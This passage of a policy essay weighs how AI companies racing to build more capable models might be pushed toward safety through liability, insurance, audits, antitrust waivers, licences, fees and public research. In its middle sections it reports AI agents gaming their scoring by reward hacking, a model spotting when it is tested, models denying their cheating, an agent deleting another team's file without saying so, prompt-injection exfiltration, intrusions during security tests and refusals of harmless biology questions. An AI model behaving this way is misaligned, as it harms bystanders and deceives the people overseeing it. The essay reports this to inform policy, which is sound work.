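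Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed. Each company gains as much as before from going faster, so the race continues. The audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The drop would be larger, but the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety share would lower the risk from 5.8 to 4.1 percent.

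Speed matters far more than safety spending in these results, partly because of how Gan assumes safety research works. Half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of it, so five times the computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. If more computing power helped safety research more than that, audits that led companies to use more of it for that research would look better.

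Perfect openness would also slow the race. If every company published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to go slowly as the group does. Real companies publish late or not at all, and discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Still, openness could in principle produce pacing, which complicates the complaint that pacing would mean ending open-source AI.

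All these figures depend on judgement rather than measurement. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose the value of a head start so that three companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes a fast race and shows what would have to be true for companies to choose it, but it cannot show that they are in one.

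With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. When the starting risk is below about 12 percent, the companies never choose to spend half of their computing power on research, whatever the value of a head start. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates are not based on a takeoff at full speed. The finding that a common rule is safer than a race is more reliable than any particular number.

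The companies in this model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so the model leaves out the main reason to think competition might make them more careful.

### An online race between strangers

Experiments can show how people behave in a race, although the stakes are small. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each played a company racing against one competitor. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

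| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

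The prize was so large that a player could gain by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins the race with 110.4 points. Even where the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10 percent, so the player's expected score is about 99 points.

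Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, which is the effect in the study's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round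 choice. The effect also seemed to disappear when the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

Patterns that researchers find after their predictions fail are more likely to be due to chance, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment. It also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone had a competitor. A fair test would need some people to develop the technology alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models are mostly about harm to others. Still, the copying is consistent with the provisions that let Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards if a rival is careless.

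### The case that competition produces care

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the race between AI companies has made AI safer. *Alignment* means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Companies under pressure to release new models need to find out quickly whether those models misbehave, so they have built tools to test them. One is Petri, an AI agent that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to get it to deceive, flatter or sabotage. A separate model then scores the results.

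Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, now leads alignment at Anthropic. Rinehart quotes him as saying that researchers finally have a measure of alignment they can work to improve. On that measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misbehaved much less by the end of 2025, even as they became more capable. Rinehart admits that xAI was an exception and that the trend may not last.

He bases this on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people cannot know in advance what will make them safer and have to search for it. Each mistake they correct makes the next easier to correct. If so, stopping AI because the next step might be dangerous would also stop people from learning how to manage the danger.

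Rinehart's case would be stronger if he added that customers reward aligned models. A company that lets an AI agent write software or handle its accounts will lose money if the agent cheats, so it should pay more for one that doesn't, and developers should compete to supply it. The makers of the best AI models would then have the most to gain from care, and the formal models of an AI race would have left out the customers who matter most. OpenAI made much the same argument to its critics in 2024.

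A weakness in the first part of the argument is that a model may learn to pass an audit instead of learning to behave well. OpenAI's Astra, for example, could often detect that it was being tested. A company that keeps improving its score on one tool should also check its models with tests it did not use during development.

New figures allow a rough check of the second part. On December 1, 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat (known as reward hacking). Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

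According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The best seven models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete as hard as anyone, so their scores support Rinehart against the view that competition must ruin safety. But Google and xAI face the same competition and were selling models that cheated about half the time or more. If customers reliably punished cheating, those models should have improved or disappeared. The gap in scores, nearly eighty to one, suggests that a company's training choices matter a great deal, whatever pressure it is under.

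Customers may not have known which models were safer. Most public figures on model safety come from the developers, so buyers had no easy way to compare models. If Rinehart is right, the worst scores should fall now that anyone can look them up. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Kolter also chaired OpenAI's safety committee as of May 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about a ranking that puts OpenAI first. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, whose models did badly.

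### What buyers notice

Better information helps only with faults that buyers care about. Buyers will usually notice when an agent's code does not run, as Fairchild's customers noticed failing transistors. They may not notice for a long time if the agent has altered the test meant to catch the fault. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models failing to admit that they had cheated. When a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. More capable models were just as likely to cheat as less capable ones, so paying for the most capable model does not guarantee an honest one.

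Buyers also have good reason to worry about attackers hiding instructions in a web page or document to make an agent, for example, send out private files. Gray Swan's results again varied enormously between models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against one of Nvidia's open models. Google therefore sold one of the models most resistant to attackers and one of the worst for cheating, so a buyer learns little from hearing only that a company is "good at safety."

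Some harm falls on people near the buyer. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The person who gave the instruction got the space and might have been pleased. The other team would have found the file missing and might not have learned why.

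Other harm falls on strangers. Gray Swan found that safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons weaken when a user persists. An accountant whose agent does careful work cannot notice this weakness and, apart from general concern for the public, has no reason to pay for a better safeguard. Strict safeguards can even annoy customers by making a model refuse harmless questions about biology.

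Customers have the least influence over AI models that nobody can buy yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an internal research model, so its developer had no sales of it to lose. In Gan's model, half the danger in the 18-month race comes from training more capable systems, which happens before customers can judge them.

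## Measures that would make care pay or bind every company

Customers put little pressure on a company over harm to strangers or over a model that nobody can buy yet. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks each company should judge for itself. He answered the calls for pacing by saying that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

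A decision that makes sense for a company can be bad for everyone else. In the earlier invented example, three more months of tests would cost a firm $300 million, or $700 million if a rival might release first. The tests would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society but only $200 million to the firm, which can lose at most $20 billion, so the firm skips the tests. The table shows what the firm would do under each of the main proposals if they worked as intended.

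| Measure | Effect on the firm | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gains $200 million from testing | Release | Release |
| Liability, if the firm could pay all $100 billion | Gains $1 billion from testing | Wait | Wait |
| $20 billion of insurance, priced by risk | Gains $400 million from testing | Wait | Release |
| Audit backed by a $1 million fine | Gains $201 million from testing | Release | Release |
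| Antitrust waiver | May agree with a similar rival to wait, but both would lose $100 million | Release | Release |
| Licence that requires the tests | Cannot release without them | Wait | Wait |
| Fee of $800 million for skipping the tests | Gains $1 billion from testing | Wait | Wait |
| Public research that shortens the tests to one month | Waiting costs $100 million, or $233 million with a rival | Wait | Release |

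### Liability

Liability means that a firm has to pay for the harm it causes. Being liable for only part of the harm can be enough to make the firm in the example wait. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of the damages victims can recover, so the firm waits once those damages exceed $30 billion, or $70 billion if it has a rival. A firm worth $20 billion cannot pay either sum, even if the law requires it to.

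There is good evidence that this limit affects behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, which found that firms take less care when bankruptcy would protect them from the full cost.

The limit matters less for the largest AI developers than it did. In 2025 the same study judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion claim, but that most AI start-ups could not. It judged that the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money after an accident. Investors have since valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A company of that size has far more than $30 billion to lose, so bankruptcy would protect it mainly from larger claims, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. But the company would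 need to sell more shares to pay its victims, and the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

Victims also have to win in court. If they had a one in four chance of recovering the full $100 billion, the firm would expect to pay $25 billion and would still skip the tests. The usual standard is negligence, which requires victims to show that the firm did not take reasonable care. Courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does, so skipping a test may look reasonable if every developer skips it. This makes negligence weakest when competition leads all developers to cut safety. *Strict liability* avoids this problem by making a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, but it can discourage useful products whose makers keep little of the benefit.

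Bryan and Teodoridis, who raised that concern, still say economic theory favours liability over bans for a technology that regulators do not yet understand, because a court can wait to see what the harm is. They also describe a less obvious risk, an idea from the economist Joshua Gans. Suppose there are two ways to build a model, and only the first has been tried. It has been useful but has done some harm. Heavy damages might push companies towards the second, which could be just as dangerous and less useful.

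A revised European product liability law treats software as a product and makes producers pay for injuries caused by defects, without requiring proof of negligence. It was due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. American victims mostly have to rely on older law, because the new state AI safety laws provide for fines, not compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the firm in the example must buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $400 million if the chance of an accident is 2 percent and $200 million if it is 1 percent, so the tests save the firm $200 million in premiums. They are already worth another $200 million to the firm because an accident would still bankrupt it. The total is more than the tests cost, so a firm without a rival would wait.

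This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has done the tests. If the insurer charges every firm the same, a firm saves nothing by testing. Insurance can even make firms more careless, like the owner with a generous fire policy in Arrow's argument. Economists call this *moral hazard*.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when insurers reduce harm overall despite this effect. Cristian Trout, who wrote it, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not pay for the research. He first looks for reasons firms take too little care without insurance, and finds several in frontier AI, especially for large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Companies are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and many founders are overconfident. One company's disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as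 the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did.

Then he considers whether insurers could correct these problems, and here frontier AI lacks most of the conditions for success:

- Few companies will buy enough cover unless the law requires it.
- Standard policies exclude many of the worst accidents, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.
- No specialised insurer exists for these risks. American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.
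- Insurers have almost no past losses or court rulings from which to set a price.
- The law does not clearly say who must pay for which harm.

Trout proposes requiring only the few companies at the frontier to insure against catastrophic risks named in the law, for at least about $2 billion each. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a company that insures itself is under no outside pressure. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, but that above about $500 million there might be no offers. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer they own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they refused.

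With $2 billion of cover, the tests in the example would reduce a fair premium by only $20 million, which would hardly affect the firm's decision. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, because a developer that could not get cover would have to stop. In effect, the insurer would be a private licensing authority, and it might be a mutual, owned by its customers. Trout argues that members of a mutual watch one another closely because they share the losses, and he says most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involved mutuals. But members of a mutual for AI developers would also share an interest in avoiding delays.

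The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could compare one developer's risk with another's, because insurers have struggled to do so for cyberattacks. Trout replies that an insurer can still demand specific precautions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. He adds that insurers as a group have priced cyberattacks fairly well. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32.4 percent of cyber insurance premiums. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of, such as the side effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the first AI catastrophe could easily be another.

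Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires insurance. Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies, so the gap in coverage may be growing.

### Audits and who pays for them

An audit changes a company's decision only if somebody acts on the result. The firm in the example saves $100 million by skipping the tests when it has no rival. To deter it, the penalty must be more than $100 million if auditors catch every firm that skips them, or more than $200 million if they catch only half. With a rival, the firm saves $500 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion if auditors catch half. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Losing customers, insurance or permission to release the model could cost a company much more.

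The auditor also needs a reason to report bad news. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they report that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

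AI companies currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

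On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude and that the two companies were forming a joint business group. Accenture profits when businesses trust Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its sales.

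METR's position is stronger because it takes no money from AI companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot block their findings, a commitment it made in September, and METR can object publicly if Anthropic removes details. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

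Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, proposes making such checks compulsory through the rules for listed companies. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, she models her proposal on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting work, and many companies must have an independent auditor confirm this. Zhang would apply similar rules to the most important AI safety controls and have regulators look into serious weaknesses.

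The idea suits the kind of mistake that AI companies have been making. Zhang notes that Claude models broke into other organisations' computers in four separate incidents during outside security tests. Investigators traced these to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to badly set up test environments. Careful procedures can prevent such errors. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives must also personally certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. A company can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as it might a fine.

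The proposal's main weakness is that securities law protects shareholders, who cannot lose more than their shares are worth. In the example, the tests would be worth $200 million to shareholders, the same as to the firm, so even fully informed shareholders might prefer to release. The rule would also miss developers that have not sold shares to the public. And there is no agreed standard for an adequate AI safety control, comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors apply.

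Zhang reports that the Trump administration objects to compulsory testing on the grounds that it would make America lose its lead over China. This is a fair objection to long reviews, but evaluators who work inside a company while it trains a model need not delay the model much. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments but sets no penalty for companies that skip them.

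### Agreements between rivals

Some companies would be willing to wait if their rivals waited too. Two firms like the one in the example, but with $40 billion each to lose, would both be $100 million better off if neither released early. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking American antitrust law.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how courts would approach such an agreement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

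Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety would pass this test. Companies could probably test one another's models, share reports of accidents and develop safety tools together. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models in 2025. Companies would have to be more careful when testing unreleased models, because sharing information about prices or launch dates could help them avoid competing.

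Agreements to pause are riskier. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because it limits output |
| Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
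| The law requires a pause | None |

This helps settle the disagreement between Amodei, who asked for a waiver, and Altman, who thought companies could begin without one. Altman is probably right that companies can admit evaluators and share safety research without a waiver, but Amodei is right to worry about an agreement on speed.

Felstead describes several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. An existing law on joint research guarantees that participants are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount, but it does not cover limits on output. Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific safety problems. It could also exempt the exchange of safety information, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. The government's two antitrust agencies, which withdrew their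 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, could act faster by publishing new guidance. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could reverse it, so only Congress can offer reliable protection.

A waiver lets companies wait together but gives them no new reason to do so. The two $40 billion firms would use it, but two $20 billion firms would not, because they would lose money even if they both waited. They might be more interested in using their talks to keep prices up.

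It is therefore reasonable to suspect a cartel. Arrow's replacement effect implies that companies with profitable products may be happy to delay new ones for reasons unrelated to safety. An exception that covered only named dangers and expired after a few months would be harder to abuse. Weaker competition could make companies either more or less responsible. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on firms that care about both profit and morality. Fierce competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to sell anything, but it also means the firm gives up less profit by acting on its scruples.

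A private agreement also leaves out anyone who refuses to sign, while a common rule covers every company. Such a rule raises no antitrust problem, because companies may always obey the law. In Gan's model, it reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint does. Amodei's plan of November 2026 therefore relies on Congress.

### Licences and limits on computing power

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission to train or release certain models. In May 2023, Altman suggested to the US Senate that an agency should grant such licences. If the licence required the tests in the example, every firm would have to run them, even one with little to lose, and a domestic rival could no longer profit by skipping them.

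But officials would have to know which tests to require. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft of the EU AI Act, published in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the phrase "large language model". They would restrict a technology in advance only to prevent harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Some dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, now seem to meet that standard. Officials would find it much harder to write a licence condition for a danger nobody has thought of.

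A rough calculation shows why a regulator needs to know which models are dangerous. Suppose it can't tell, so it requires the same tests for all of them. Testing ten models costs $3 billion in total. If the tests bring a benefit of $1 billion for each dangerous model and nothing for the rest, the policy breaks even when three of the ten are dangerous. With fewer, its costs exceed its benefits, even before counting what users lose by getting every model three months late.

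Foreign competition also reduces the benefit. When customers move from the firm to a domestic rival, the country's economy loses little. If the rival is abroad, the country loses the $400 million that the firm expects to lose, which brings the total cost of the tests to $700 million. If the accident would have happened at home, the tests are still worth $1 billion to the country, but its net gain falls from $700 million to $300 million. The country also remains at risk from the foreign model if that model is just as dangerous and its developer skips the tests. So a country can gain from licensing its own developers, but it gains much more if other countries do the same.

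Regulating only the most dangerous uses is one way to limit these costs. Bryan and Teodoridis describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it can be best to keep a new technology out of high-risk industries until its use in safer ones has shown how it behaves. A nuclear power plant, for example, would wait to adopt AI until other businesses had learned to control it. Such a delay would do little about an accident during training, before anyone had adopted the AI.

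A cap on the computing power used to train a model would keep the model less powerful than it might otherwise have been, though it would not make the company test it. It would also be easier to enforce than most rules, because few companies make the chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The EU and California already use the amount of computing power in training to decide which models their laws cover, but neither limits it.

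Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap would hold back a particular ability only for a time. A cap could also stop useful safety work. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to align with their users' aims. If this continues, limiting model size could prevent discoveries that would make models safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are few firms, reducing their resources can lead them to cut back on safety.

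In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary reviews. Zhang notes that voters overwhelmingly supported moratoria on building data centres in the November elections, but have not united behind AI safety rules. Local moratoria make computing power scarcer and more expensive, but they apply equally to data centres that train dangerous models and those that serve ordinary customers, and companies can build elsewhere.

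### A fee on going faster

Governments could also let companies hurry but charge them for the risk this creates. Economists call this a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. In the example, skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the risk of a $100 billion accident, and the firm can pay for only $20 billion of the damage. The fee should be 1 percent of the other $80 billion, or $800 million. A firm facing this fee would do the tests even if it had a rival.

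Unlike a licence, a fee leaves room for exceptions. If delaying a model would cost a firm $2 billion, perhaps because the model is unusually valuable, the firm can pay the fee and release it. But to set the fee, the government has to estimate the risk in dollars. If it estimated half the true figure, it would charge $400 million, and a firm with a rival would pay that and skip the tests. Karnofsky argued that reliable estimates of this kind may be decades away.

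A fee normally requires a government with the power to collect it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) suggests one that companies would pay voluntarily. A neutral organisation would help competing AI companies share computing power, data and some of their designs. It would charge for each deal and spend the money on alignment research.

Suppose two companies are worth $100 billion each, and sharing would add 2 percent to their combined value, or $4 billion. Finding what to share, writing a contract and checking that both comply would cost them $5 billion, so they don't share. The matchmaker can do all this cheaply. If the deal speeds up development enough to add one percentage point to the risk of a $100 billion accident, the fee is $1 billion. The companies still gain $3 billion, so they have good reason to take part. Kapelko doesn't expect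 them to avoid the fee by dealing with each other directly after the first deal, because the matchmaker could shut them out of later deals worth much more.

The obvious objection is that the matchmaker causes the acceleration it charges for, since these companies would not have made a deal without it. The plan reduces the danger only if the research removes more risk than the deal adds. Kapelko shows that this depends on how much of the research also makes models more capable, as alignment research often does. Say that a dollar of pure safety research does *A* units of good, and that a dollar of research that only speeds up the race does *B* units of harm. If a share *ρ* of the money ends up speeding up the race, the fund does more good than harm when

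*A* × (1 − *ρ*) > *B* × *ρ*, or *ρ* < *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If *A* is three times *B*, the plan can still work when the fund loses up to 75 percent of its money in this way. Above that share, more deals and more money cannot make it work. In a stricter version of the model, where safety knowledge builds up gradually, a very large number of deals does harm even if only a little of the research speeds up the race.

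Kapelko would fund only projects that score below a set limit on a measure of how closely the work tracks models' general abilities. But researchers still disagree about how to classify some work, including *interpretability*, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. The plan also gives no protection against a sudden breakthrough before the fund has achieved much. Some of its parts exist elsewhere, such as pools in which competitors share patents, but nobody has tested the whole scheme. If the sharing went beyond research, it might need an antitrust exemption.

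### Public money for safety research

Companies can use the results of each other's safety research without paying for them, a problem with research that Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a better way to test models costs $500 million to develop and would save each of five companies $200 million. The total savings would be $1 billion, but no company would spend $500 million to save itself $200 million. A government could fund the work, as could an insurer that covered all five companies.

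Bryan and Teodoridis therefore think some safety work is easier to encourage outside private companies. They recommend joint projects between universities and companies, which would also teach regulators more about the risks. Critics of regulation object least to this measure, because it delays no product and does not favour large companies over small ones. If governments publish the results, foreign developers can use them too, which makes everyone safer.

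In the example, public research might find a way to do the same tests in one month instead of three. The cost would fall from $300 million to $100 million, and a firm without a rival would wait. If there is a rival, the chance that it releases first would fall from one in two to one in six, so the expected loss of customers would be about $133 million and waiting would cost about $233 million in all. The $20 billion firm would still narrowly choose to skip the tests, but the $40 billion firm would now do them without an agreement or a law.

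Public funding has weaknesses too. Academics also follow incentives, and Bryan and Teodoridis note that academics choose projects partly by what journals will publish and funders will support. Some publicly funded work will make models more capable as well as safer, as in Kapelko's scheme. Governments may also pay for research that a company would have done anyway.

Access may be a bigger obstacle to independent testing than money. Britain already pays for such testing through its AI Security Institute, but researchers outside the companies usually need a developer's permission to study a model before its release. A law that gave qualified public researchers the kind of access METR has at Anthropic would make public money more effective, and companies would no longer have to choose and pay their own examiners.
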